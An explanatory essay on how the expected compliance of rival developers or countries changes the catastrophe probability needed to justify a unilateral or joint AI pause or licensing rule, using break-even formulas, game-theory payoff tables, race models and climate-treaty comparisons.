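# Restricting AI alone or together: how expected compliance changes the catastrophe probability needed to justify a pause or licensing rule

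## What changes when a restriction is adopted alone

A restriction on advanced AI slows, limits or sets conditions on the development of the most capable AI systems. A company that pauses stops training more capable systems for a time. A licensing rule requires developers to get government approval before they train or release a system above some level of capability. People who favour such measures think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count as catastrophic any event, or set of related events, that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Their essay, *Against racing to AGI*, is about artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of thinking.

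Restrictions take money and time, and both their drawbacks and their benefits depend on what competing frontier developers do. These are the other companies or state projects that build AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. If all of them pause together, each roughly keeps its place, but if only one pauses, the others can pull ahead and will go on creating whatever risk they were creating before.

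The problem became practical in September 2026, when the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Huamani and Chan (2026) of the Associated Press pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depended on mutual action and, to an extent, on government regulation. Whether that caution is reasonable or merely convenient depends on how the catastrophe probability needed to justify slowing down changes when a company acts alone.

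### Weighing a cost against a probability

Take a company that is deciding whether to stop training its next model for six months. The pause has a fairly certain cost. Its benefit is a lower chance of something terrible that might never have happened anyway. To compare the two, economists use expected value: multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 1% chance of losing $500 billion has an expected cost of $5 billion, so a decider who goes by expected value would pay up to $5 billion to be rid of it. (Someone who would pay extra to avoid ruin can put a larger figure on the loss.)

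This gives the simplest version of the rule. Restrict if

probability of catastrophe × loss avoided > cost of the restriction.

The break-even probability, p*, is the cost of the restriction divided by the loss it avoids. The restriction is worth having only if the chance of catastrophe is above p*.

Both examples here use invented figures. Suppose the company would lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, and a six-month pause by every developer would halve the risk but cost the company $10 billion. The loss avoided is $500 billion, so p* is 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. Now suppose a country considering a licensing rule puts the loss from a catastrophe at $30 trillion. The rule would remove a fifth of the risk if every country had one, and it would cost the economy $60 billion in delays and paperwork. The loss avoided is $6 trillion, so p* is 60 ÷ 6,000, or 1%.

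A government can count harm to all its citizens, or to everyone on earth, while a company may count only what happens to its owners. The two can therefore agree about the danger and still have very different break-even probabilities. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end for good. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

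### When rivals carry on

A restriction adopted alone reduces risk less than a shared one, because it covers only part of the activity that creates the risk. It also does more harm to the party that adopts it, which loses ground to competitors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that if the United States alone stopped work on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every economically relevant field), it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

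Suppose the company is one of five developers that do equal amounts of frontier work. If it pauses alone, it pays the original $10 billion and loses another $30 billion in customers and market position. It also provides only a fifth of the benefit, so the loss avoided falls from $500 billion to $100 billion. The break-even probability p*, which is the cost divided by the loss avoided, is now 40 ÷ 100, or 40%, compared with 2% for a pause by all five. It rises twentyfold because the cost is four times as large and the benefit is a fifth as large. A company that is only mildly worried about catastrophe should therefore accept a pause by all five but should not pause alone.

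Even that is optimistic, because some of the work the company gives up moves to competitors, along with customers and some of the engineers and investors. If three-quarters of the abandoned work moves to the other four companies, total frontier work falls by 5% instead of 20%. The loss avoided drops to $25 billion against a cost of $40 billion, so p* is 160%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, no level of danger would justify this pause on its direct effects alone.

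The country fares better because it is bigger. Suppose it hosts half of all frontier work, half of the work the rule displaces moves abroad, and the damage to its competitive position adds $180 billion to the cost. The loss avoided is then a quarter of $6 trillion, or $1.5 trillion. The cost is $240 billion, so p* rises from 1% to 16%.

These examples rest on a handful of quantities that have ordinary meanings:

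- Participation is the share of the risk-creating activity that belongs to those who restrict themselves: a fifth for the company, half for the country.
- Leakage is the fraction of the abandoned activity that turns up again among developers outside the restriction. A town that bans a polluting factory and watches it reopen across the river has leakage of 100%.
- Defection means carrying on, openly or secretly, with what an agreement forbids.
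- Compliance means that rivals adopt the restriction and then keep it. If there is a 50% chance that a rival signs, and an 80% chance that it keeps its word having signed, the compliance probability is 40%.

The benefit of restricting alone also depends on how careful the companies that take over the displaced work are. The blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that AI companies can take burdensome precautions only while they have a lead, and that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and companies would adopt riskier strategies. In the five-company example, the remaining benefit would disappear if the displaced work became just a third riskier at the companies that took it over.

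The examples also assume that risk rises and falls with the total amount of frontier work, which may be wrong. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the more advanced of two firms is ahead of safety research and institutions. A pause by only the second-place firm therefore removes no risk, however large that firm is, because the leader sets the frontier. A pause by the leader stops the frontier from advancing, at least until the other firm catches up.

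### Whether trust can help

The rivals whose behavior we have been forecasting are making the same decision as the first party, and they are watching the first party as they make it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, has two simple models of this situation, with opposite implications for diplomacy.

The better-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times in 1950. The name comes from a story about two arrested partners. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present an AI version to illustrate the view they oppose. In the table below, A and B are countries,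 and each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. A should race either way, and the same goes for B, so both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both paused. Trusting B doesn't change A's best choice. If A thinks that B will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q to A on average and racing is worth 2 + 2q, which is more even if A is certain that B will pause. A treaty would need penalties or rewards large enough to make pausing worth more than racing.

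The other model is the assurance game, or stag hunt, named after a fable in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. It differs only slightly from the prisoner's dilemma, in that racing when a rival has paused is worse than pausing too, perhaps because the winner might well lose control of what it builds.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
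| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to do whatever B does. Pausing is worth 3q and racing is worth 1 + q, so A should pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause. The threshold of one-half depends on these particular payoffs. Anything that makes A more confident that B will pause, such as inspections or a record of kept promises, can change what A does even if nobody is punished.

Researchers differ on which table fits AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, say that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that the right table depends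 on how the advantage of being first compares with the perceived risks. Countries tend to accelerate when the advantage is larger. They may still accelerate when the risks are larger, but cooperation becomes more stable.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely catastrophe must be before a country would do better under a mutual pause than by racing alone. It assumes that a country racing alone either wins or loses control and causes a catastrophe, and that nothing happens if neither country builds. Racing alone is then better than a mutual pause only if the probability of catastrophe is below W ÷ (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the badness of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and an assurance game above it, meaning that each country prefers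 to pause if the other does. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but that does affect how sure a country must be that its rival will pause before pausing itself.

Each country applies its own estimate of the danger. Suppose A puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and B puts it at 2%. A would keep a mutual pause, but B would race whatever A did. Knowing this, A would race too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such asymmetric cases as a variety of prisoner's dilemma. A country that hopes to rely on trust therefore needs its rival to think the danger is high too.

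### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about pausing often go wrong because people are answering different questions:

- Would a joint restriction be worth its cost?
- Would a lone restriction be worth its cost if nobody followed?
- Would a lone restriction bring about a joint one?

The company with four equal competitors can consistently support a joint pause and reject a lone one. An estimated 10% chance of catastrophe is well above the 2% needed to justify the joint pause but well below the 40% needed to justify the lone one, even before accounting for leakage. A chief executive who calls for everyone to slow down while continuing to train models may be insincere, but that behaviour alone doesn't show it.

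In both payoff tables, a mutual pause is better than a mutual race, and a side does worst if it pauses while its rival keeps racing. The tables differ on whether one side's pause would lead the other to pause too. If A visibly stops in the prisoner's dilemma, B's best reply is to keep racing, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. In the assurance game, B's best reply is to stop as well, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. A can predict this, so it can stop with some confidence.

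An assessment of a lone restriction should not assume that other countries will follow, or that none will. In the comments under the essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, its author complained that supporters of a "stop-gap" national pause were simply assuming it would lead to a global one, and asked whether it would be worse than no pause if it didn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country which refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, partly because its racing would convince them that they must race too. If they are right, a lone restriction is worth more than its direct effects suggest.

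The form of the restriction also matters. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a lone pause in which the company resumes training if its example does not cause others to pause. The company loses ground only while the pause lasts, and the benefit is mainly a chance of bringing the others in. It would therefore be a mistake to evaluate this plan as a permanent lone pause.

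The first step is to write out the break-even rule in full, with separate results for a lone, a conditional and a joint restriction. Game models then show how rivals' choices affect the rule. The next step is to estimate how much risk moves to developers who continue, and whether someone else would have built the same systems anyway. Those estimates are needed before considering one company stopping alone, one country going first, and how often agreements are kept. The last step is to examine promises that depend on what others do and ways to make compliance more likely, and to apply the whole calculation to a national licensing rule.

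## Calculating the break-even probability

The examples of the company with four equal competitors and the country with half of all frontier work required separate calculations. A single formula can cover both, along with every case between restricting alone and restricting together. The formula is an illustration made for this comparison, not a published result, though economists who study climate treaties worked out most of its parts long ago.

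### Building the formula

A joint restriction costs the adopter K and, if everyone complies, removes a fraction r of the catastrophe risk. L is the loss from a catastrophe, as the adopter counts it. The loss avoided is L × r, so the break-even probability p* is K ÷ (L × r).

Now suppose that rivals adopt the restriction and keep it with probability q. If they do, the adopter bears only K. Otherwise it also suffers the competitive loss D, so its expected cost is K + (1 − q)D.

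The benefit shrinks as well. When rivals carry on, the restriction reaches only the adopter's own share of the activity, s. A fraction λ (the Greek letter lambda) of the abandoned work leaks to rivals, where each unit is m times as risky. For every unit of risk that the adopter gives up, λm units come back, which leaves a net reduction of 1 − λm. A lone restriction thus removes r × s × (1 − λm) of the total risk, where a joint one removes r. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

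p* = [K + (1 − q)D] ÷ {L × r × [q + (1 − q) × s × (1 − λm)]}

If q is 1, everything to do with rivals drops out and p* is K ÷ (L × r), as before. If q is 0, p* is (K + D) ÷ [L × r × s × (1 − λm)]. Dividing the lone threshold by the joint one shows how much higher the bar is for going alone:

lone p* ÷ joint p* = (1 + D ÷ K) ÷ [s × (1 − λm)]

L and r cancel out of this ratio, so two people who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be can still agree on the ratio if they agree about the competitive loss, the adopter's share and the leakage. For the company whose abandoned work mostly went to competitors, the ratio is 4 ÷ (0.2 × 0.25), or 80, which raises the threshold from 2% to 160%.

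### A worked example

Suppose all losses are measured in hundredths of the catastrophe loss, so L = 100. The restriction costs the adopter 1 if everyone joins (K = 1) and a further 2 if rivals carry on (D = 2). It would halve the risk if everyone complied (r = 0.5). The adopter accounts for 40% of the risk-creating activity (s = 0.4), half of the activity it gives up moves to its rivals (λ = 0.5), and they are exactly as careful as it is (m = 1). These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

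The third column of the table is the average loss the restriction would prevent if catastrophe were certain without it. Dividing the second column by the third gives p*.

| Compliance probability q | Expected cost | Loss avoided | Break-even probability p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (alone) | 3.0 | 10 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 14 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 20 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 30 | 6.7% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 40 | 3.8% |
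| 0.9 | 1.2 | 46 | 2.6% |
| 1 (joint) | 1.0 | 50 | 2% |

Raising the chance of compliance from zero to one in ten lowers the threshold by ten percentage points, while raising it from nine in ten to certainty lowers it by about half a point. Each step adds 4 to the loss avoided and takes 0.2 off the cost, but the first has a larger effect because adding 4 to 10 is a much bigger proportional increase than adding 4 to 46. A lone restriction does so little that even a small chance of bringing in everyone else accounts for a large part of its value. The threshold falls 25 times as fast at q = 0 as at q = 1.

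Whether early or later gains in compliance change a decision depends on how likely the decider thinks catastrophe is. Solving the same formula for q shows how confident an adopter must be that its rivals will comply. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% should restrict if q is above one-third. At 5%, q must be above 62.5%, and at 3%, above about 84%. A diplomatic effort that raised q from zero to one-half would cut the threshold from 30% to 6.7%, but it would not change the decision of someone who puts the chance at 3%.

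Many arguments against slowing down amount to claims that D, the loss from falling behind, is large. Suppose D is 20 instead of 2, perhaps because the adopter is a country that fears military domination. The joint threshold is still 2%, since nobody falls behind. But the threshold is 37% at q = 0.5, and below a q of about 18% no probability of catastrophe could justify the restriction. Roussel and colleagues similarly find, in modeling AI races, that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

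The formula also treats the probability of catastrophe, p, as unrelated to q. This may understate the benefit of a restriction, because rivals probably become more willing to stop as evidence of danger builds up. For example, there might be two equally likely situations, one in which the chance of catastrophe is 20% and rivals always comply, and another in which there is no danger and they never comply. On average p is 10% and q is 0.5, so the formula gives a benefit of 3. The true benefit is 5, because rivals always comply when there is danger. If rivals instead raced hardest in the most dangerous situations, the formula would overstate the benefit.

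### When no probability is high enough

In the worked example, the break-even probability for restricting alone reaches 100% when λm, the share of abandoned work that moves to rivals multiplied by their recklessness relative to the adopter's, is 0.85. Above that value, no probability of catastrophe justifies restricting alone. If half of the abandoned work moves to rivals, λm reaches 0.85 when they are 1.7 times as reckless as the adopter.

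If they are twice as reckless, λm is 1 and a lone restriction removes no risk whatsoever. The adopter has cut its own dangerous work, and the half that moved is doing as much harm as the whole did before. Beyond that, restricting alone makes catastrophe more likely. (The formula then gives a negative number, which means "never" and not "always".)

Suppose that m is 3. If rivals carry on, the restriction now increases the risk by a fifth of the amount by which a joint restriction would reduce it. The restriction therefore reduces risk on average only if q is more than one in six. For it to justify its cost as well, q has to be above 21%, even for someone who is certain of catastrophe. The catastrophe probability needed to justify the restriction is 50% at q = 0.25 and 10% at q = 0.5. At q = 0.9 it is 2.7%, almost the same as when rivals were as careful as the adopter, because their recklessness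 hardly matters if they will almost certainly stop.

The 40% used for s must be the adopter's share of the risk, which can be quite different from its share of the computing power or the engineers. If the adopter did 40% of the work and all its rivals were three times as reckless, it would create only 18% of the risk. Its lone restriction would then reduce risk by less if no work leaked, but also add less risk if work did leak, and q would need to exceed only one in twelve for the restriction to reduce risk on average.

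### How the risk adds up

These calculations still assume that risk is proportional to activity. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally made a similar assumption about public goods, which are benefits that everyone shares whether or not they helped to pay. Economists added up what each person provided to get the total. Hirshleifer considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

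Adding the developers' risks together overstates the total when those risks are large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares a race in which several powers each tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to global Russian roulette. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 41%, not 50%, because addition double-counts the cases in which more than one of them would cause it. If one developer stops, the risk falls to 34%, a reduction of 16% rather than the 20% the proportional rule would give. A lone restriction helps slightly less than that rule implies because one of the other four might cause the catastrophe anyway.

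The weakest-link rule, under which the most reckless developer alone determines the risk, changes the answer much more. If the adopter is not that developer, restricting alone achieves nothing, however large the adopter is, and the whole benefit comes from the chance that the others follow. In the worked example, the threshold rises from 20% to 56% at q = 0.1, but only from 6.7% to 8% at q = 0.5. If the adopter is the most reckless developer, restricting alone can achieve most of the benefit of a joint restriction. Suppose the next worst developer is 60% as dangerous. If the adopter halves its own risk, the overall risk falls by 40%, because the next worst developer then determines it. A joint restriction would reduce it by 50%. Ignoring leakage, the threshold for going alone is 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%, compared with 3 ÷ 20, or 15%, under the proportional rule.

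Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a public good much less severely under the weakest-link rule than when their contributions simply add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the total, so a shirker can't rely on the efforts of others. If AI risk works this way, restricting alone is usually pointless, but a developer whose rivals have all stopped has a stronger reason to stop too. The weakest-link rule may therefore make a high q more realistic, even though it also makes a lone restriction look worst.

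A third possibility is that the first developer to finish sets the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. A team's score is its ability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's precautions.

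In such a race, the adopter's share of the work matters less than its chance of finishing first. If a pause cuts that chance from 40% to 20%, its rivals gain the full 20 points because somebody always wins, so leakage is effectively 100%. A lone pause removes no risk if the rivals are equally careful, and the thresholds are then the same as for an adopter that is not the weakest link. It adds risk if the rivals are less careful. Under this rule, a developer that believes it is the most responsible has a real argument for staying in the race, although its rivals may well believe the same about themselves.

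Teams in this model also adjust their precautions to the number of competitors, an effect the formula leaves out. In one version, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If ability and precautions have equal scope to affect the score, the chance of disaster is 80% with five teams and 75% with four. When one team leaves, the others become slightly more careful, which removes only a sixteenth of the risk. Where teams know their own abilities but not their rivals', Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can sometimes make the race safer.

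*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) calls it an extreme assumption that the winner is the only source of risk, since the losers' systems could also do serious harm. In its model, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's precautions and the losers'. For plausible weights, the race becomes more dangerous as the losers' weight increases, because losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners and every team has some incentive to leave safety to the others.

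The proportional rule seems a reasonable default when many systems can each do damage and no single one determines the outcome. Someone who expects one system to become decisive should use the first-to-finish rule and be much more reluctant to restrict alone. The joint threshold is K ÷ (L × r) under all of these rules, because r is defined for the case where everyone complies.

### The same problem in climate treaties

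A country that cuts greenhouse gas emissions pays for the cuts itself, but the whole world benefits. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculates that a country considering only its own interests would set a carbon price equal to the global damage from one more ton of emissions, multiplied by its share of the world economy. If there were ten equal countries, each would set a tenth of the price that would be best for all ten together. With countries' actual sizes, the average price is about 12% of that cooperative price.

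This is the break-even formula with no competitive loss and no leakage. Nordhaus leaves trade out of this part of his analysis, so production can't move abroad and a country that acts alone loses nothing to its rivals. Acting alone looks poor even in these favourable conditions, because a country with a tenth of the activity needs a catastrophe probability ten times as high to justify restricting alone as it does to justify restricting jointly.

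The Kyoto Protocol, negotiated in 1997, limited the emissions of industrial countries but not those of developing countries. *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett, 1998) describes two ways emissions could leak to the unrestricted countries. Industries that emit a lot would move there, and fuel would become cheaper as the industrial countries bought less of it, so everyone else would burn more. Barrett cites one estimate that for every 100 tons the industrial countries cut, emissions elsewhere would rise by 5 to 10 tons, which is a λ of 0.05 to 0.1. He notes that with strong enough leakage the treaty would merely redistribute the world's emissions, which is the case where λm reaches 1.

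Climate economists don't need m, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. The harm from a training run may depend on who carries it out, so work that moves to a less careful developer can do more harm than it would have done otherwise. A climate policy would therefore need leakage of over 100% to be counterproductive, while an AI restriction could be counterproductive at 50% or less.

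Barrett also points out that partial participation made the treaty more expensive. Studies he cites put the cost of cutting one more ton at $125 to $240 in industrial countries if each met its own target at home, and at zero in China, which had no target. A government estimate was $14 to $23 if the cuts took place wherever they were cheapest. The cost gap between countries also gave industry a reason to move, which reduced the treaty's benefit. For AI, D and λ probably rise together, because customers who leave a restricted company are part of its competitive loss, and the work that follows them is part of the leakage. An estimate that combines a very large competitive loss with very little leakage, or the reverse, needs some explanation.

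The formula covers only the cases where all rivals comply or none do, but participation can also grow gradually. If some rivals join, they can be counted in s. For example, if a rival with 30% of the activity joins the adopter with 40%, while the rest carry on and leakage and costs stay the same, the threshold falls from 30% to 17%.

Such a group might not keep growing. In Nordhaus's model, each new member makes the group more ambitious, because the group then counts the damage to one more country. But this also raises the cost of membership and the incentive to leave. With identical countries, the only stable groups have two or three members, so ten countries would form five pairs and achieve a fifth of the efficient effort. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had likewise concluded that treaties without outside enforcement do little good when many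 countries share the problem. AI may be easier in this respect, since a stable pair would be enough if two countries host nearly all frontier work. But a country that leaves an AI agreement could gain power over those that stay, which doesn't usually happen with climate agreements.

### Signatories who may cheat and bystanders who may follow

The probability q is the chance that a rival will comply if it has signed a treaty, or the chance that it will copy the adopter if it has promised nothing. In the worked example, the threshold is 2.6% if a signatory has a 90% chance of complying, but 20% if a non-signatory has a 10% chance of following. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a recent treatment of climate agreements, also discusses participation and compliance separately.

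The adopter can see when a bystander refuses to follow, so it can resume work before it bears the full loss from its own restraint. But a signatory can cheat in secret while the adopter keeps restraining itself.

Joint and unilateral restrictions also differ in how much of the benefit a country can attribute to its own decision. If a treaty would not exist without its signature, the country can count the whole joint benefit. If it acts alone and others also stop, they might have stopped anyway. Barrett notes that carbon dioxide emissions fell by 7% in Britain and 12% in Germany between 1990 and 1995, although neither had adopted a radical climate policy. Britain had switched to gas and Germany had reunified. Emissions rose in the countries that imposed carbon taxes. Anyone who attributed the British and German cuts to other countries' pledges would have badly overestimated the effect of a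 pledge.

Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of pausing whatever the adopter does, and a 40% chance if the adopter pauses first. The adopter's example then raises the chance of a rival pause by only 10 percentage points. In the 30% of cases where the rival would have paused anyway, pausing removes only the adopter's own share of the risk. The threshold is therefore about 13%, rather than the 8.5% that comes from putting 0.4 into the formula directly.

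Barrett argues that getting countries to join a treaty is harder than stopping them from cheating, and that solving the first problem also solves the second. International law expects countries to keep the treaties they sign but leaves them free not to sign, and usually to withdraw. A country that cheats can do no worse than behave as if it had left, so a punishment severe and credible enough to stop countries from leaving should also stop them from cheating. His example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and participation became almost universal. When Russia later said it could not comply on time, a threat of the same sanctions, along with financial help, got it to plan for compliance. Nordhaus similarly proposes a fairly low tariff on imports from all non-members, which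 would get most countries to join for carbon prices of up to $50 a ton.

The argument assumes that the other parties will notice a violation. A factory's emissions are hard to hide for long, and a country that withdraws from a treaty has to announce it. A developer that secretly continues a training run might escape the punishment for withdrawing openly, and it would gain more because its rivals would still be holding back. A penalty large enough to keep a country in an AI agreement may therefore not be enough to make it comply.

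## How game models separate pausing alone from pausing together

In the break-even formula, the adopter has to guess q, the probability that its rivals will comply. A game model instead derives the rivals' choice from the payoffs. The modeler lists each side's options, assigns payoffs to every combination, and looks for Nash equilibria, which are combinations where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If rivals are rational, q is close to zero when the only equilibrium is a race and close to one when it is a mutual pause. If both are equilibria, as in the assurance game, q depends on what each side expects the other to do.

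### A race between two countries

Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each decide once, at the same time, whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. One of them always reaches it first. A country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control of its system, both countries get −C. A C of 10 means catastrophe is ten times as bad as a safe win is good.

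The winner loses control with probability x if it raced, and never if it paused. Roussel and colleagues set x at 15%, citing surveys of AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. The surveys only loosely support the 15% figure, because they measure general worry about advanced AI, while x is meant to be the danger that racing adds.

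"Pausing" in this model is closer to going slowly with every precaution, because a country that pauses can still win. Its chance also depends on the capability gap, which combines things like computing power, research progress and GDP, and on technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), which determines how much luck matters. Racing multiplies a country's odds of winning by e^B, where B is x ÷ σ. With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5, so racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5. Two equal countries each have a 50% chance if they make the same choice, but if only one races, it wins 82% of the time.

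A country should pause if C is high enough, and the threshold depends on what its rival does.

If the rival pauses: C > W × (1 − e^−B) × chance of losing ÷ x − 1

If the rival races: C > (1 − x) × W × (e^B − 1) × chance of losing ÷ x − 1

A country's chance of losing is calculated assuming both countries make the same choice. The table gives the thresholds when the winner takes everything, for two equal countries and for a gap of 0.1. With that gap, the leader has a 73% chance of winning under the same assumption.

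| | C needed if the rival pauses | C needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Laggard | 2.8 | 13.4 |

Pausing lowers an equal country's chance of winning by 32 percentage points, whether the rival pauses (from 82% to 50%) or races (from 50% to 18%). But it reduces the risk of catastrophe much more if the rival also pauses. In that case, the country is the only source of danger, so its pause removes a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. If the rival races, the country's pause cuts the chance only from 15% to 12.3%, because the reckless rival usually wins.

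These thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". For equal countries, both race if C is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each country wants to do what the other does, which they call Trust. If C is above 8.9, both pause regardless of what each expects the other to do, which they call Safe Harmony.

The fourth world, Subversion, needs a larger gap. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries race. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though it knows the laggard will race, and the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. Racing is free in Roussel and colleagues' model, so even a country with almost no hope of winning may as well try. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology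 unless it catches up.

A smaller gap can have the opposite effect. With a gap of 0.1 and a C between 4.3 and 13.4, the leader prefers to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard prefers to do whatever the leader does. If it correctly judges how much the leader fears catastrophe, it can predict that the leader will pause, so both pause.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people may overestimate the upside of racing. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds for equal countries fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners has less effect on who wins when the race depends more on luck.

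### From catastrophe costs to probabilities

Roussel and colleagues fix the risk and ask how bad a catastrophe must be. To get a break-even probability, we can fix C and solve the same equations for x, a step they don't take themselves. The difficulty is that B is x ÷ σ, so in their model a more dangerous race is also a faster one. Holding B at 1.5 separates the two, and the question becomes how dangerous a given gain in speed would have to be before a country should give it up. With C at 10 and W at 1, the answers are:

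| | Risk needed if the rival pauses | Risk needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries | 3.5% | 13.7% |
| Leader | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| Laggard | 5.2% | 18.8% |

x is the overall probability of catastrophe if both countries race, so the right-hand column gives p* for a lone pause. The left-hand column gives the risk above which a country would comply with a mutual pause.

Between the two figures, the decision depends on q, the probability that the rival pauses. A country that is as capable as its rival and puts the risk from racing at 5% should pause if q is at least 60%. The required q falls to 25% at a risk of 8%, and to about 13% at 10%. A gap in capability narrows the range of risks in which q matters. For equally capable countries, that range runs from 3.5% to 13.7%. With a gap of 0.1, it runs from 5.2%, where the laggard becomes willing to pause, to 7.8%, where the leader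 would pause regardless of q.

These results change if cutting corners makes a country faster, as it does in the original equations. With C at 10, a country evenly matched with a racing rival should then pause only if x is below about 17% (or so close to 100% that winning is worthless). Above that, the rival gains so much speed by cutting corners that a careful country almost never wins, so its care rarely protects anyone. Someone who argues that greater danger strengthens the case for pausing alone is therefore assuming that the danger doesn't come with a large gain in speed.

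### Why the models disagree

Most of the other models derive from the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, which became a journal article in 2016 and gives much less reason to expect restraint. Each team gets 1 for a successful AI project and 0 for a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival and can be at most 1. At the highest enmity, losing to the rival is therefore as bad as a disaster, which makes C zero in Roussel and colleagues' terms. Setting C to zero in the equations above raises the thresholds for equal countries from 3.5% to 39% and from 13.7% to 64%.

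Making teams less hostile therefore greatly reduces the chance of disaster in the older model. With five teams that each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the chance is 80%. With two such teams it is 50%, and it falls to zero if each considers the other's success only half as bad as a disaster.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023) keeps Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs but adds luck, so the highest score no longer guarantees victory. It calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and its measure of decisiveness is the same as 1 ÷ σ. In its model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, which agrees with Roussel and colleagues' finding that uncertainty favours pausing.

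They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was rapidly increasing its spending. The history fits the model, but the war also became much more urgent for the United States in those years, so it is hard to know how much the narrower estimates contributed to the increase in spending.

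The two models also differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's progress. For two hostile teams, the chance of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model rises from 50% to 67% if everybody's ability is public, because rivals that discover they are closely matched take less care over safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than each country knowing only its own ability when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it is safer, because countries that learn they are far apart compete less. In the case they plot, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous option above a decisiveness of 6. Roussel and colleagues' two values of σ, 0.1 and 0.2, correspond to a decisiveness of 10 and 5, so reasonable guesses fall on both sides of that threshold. Inspections that reveal progress as well as compliance could therefore raise or lower the risk.

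Katzke and Futerman are the most optimistic about how much trust countries need to cooperate. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should therefore hold back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries could cooperate even if verification were far from perfect.

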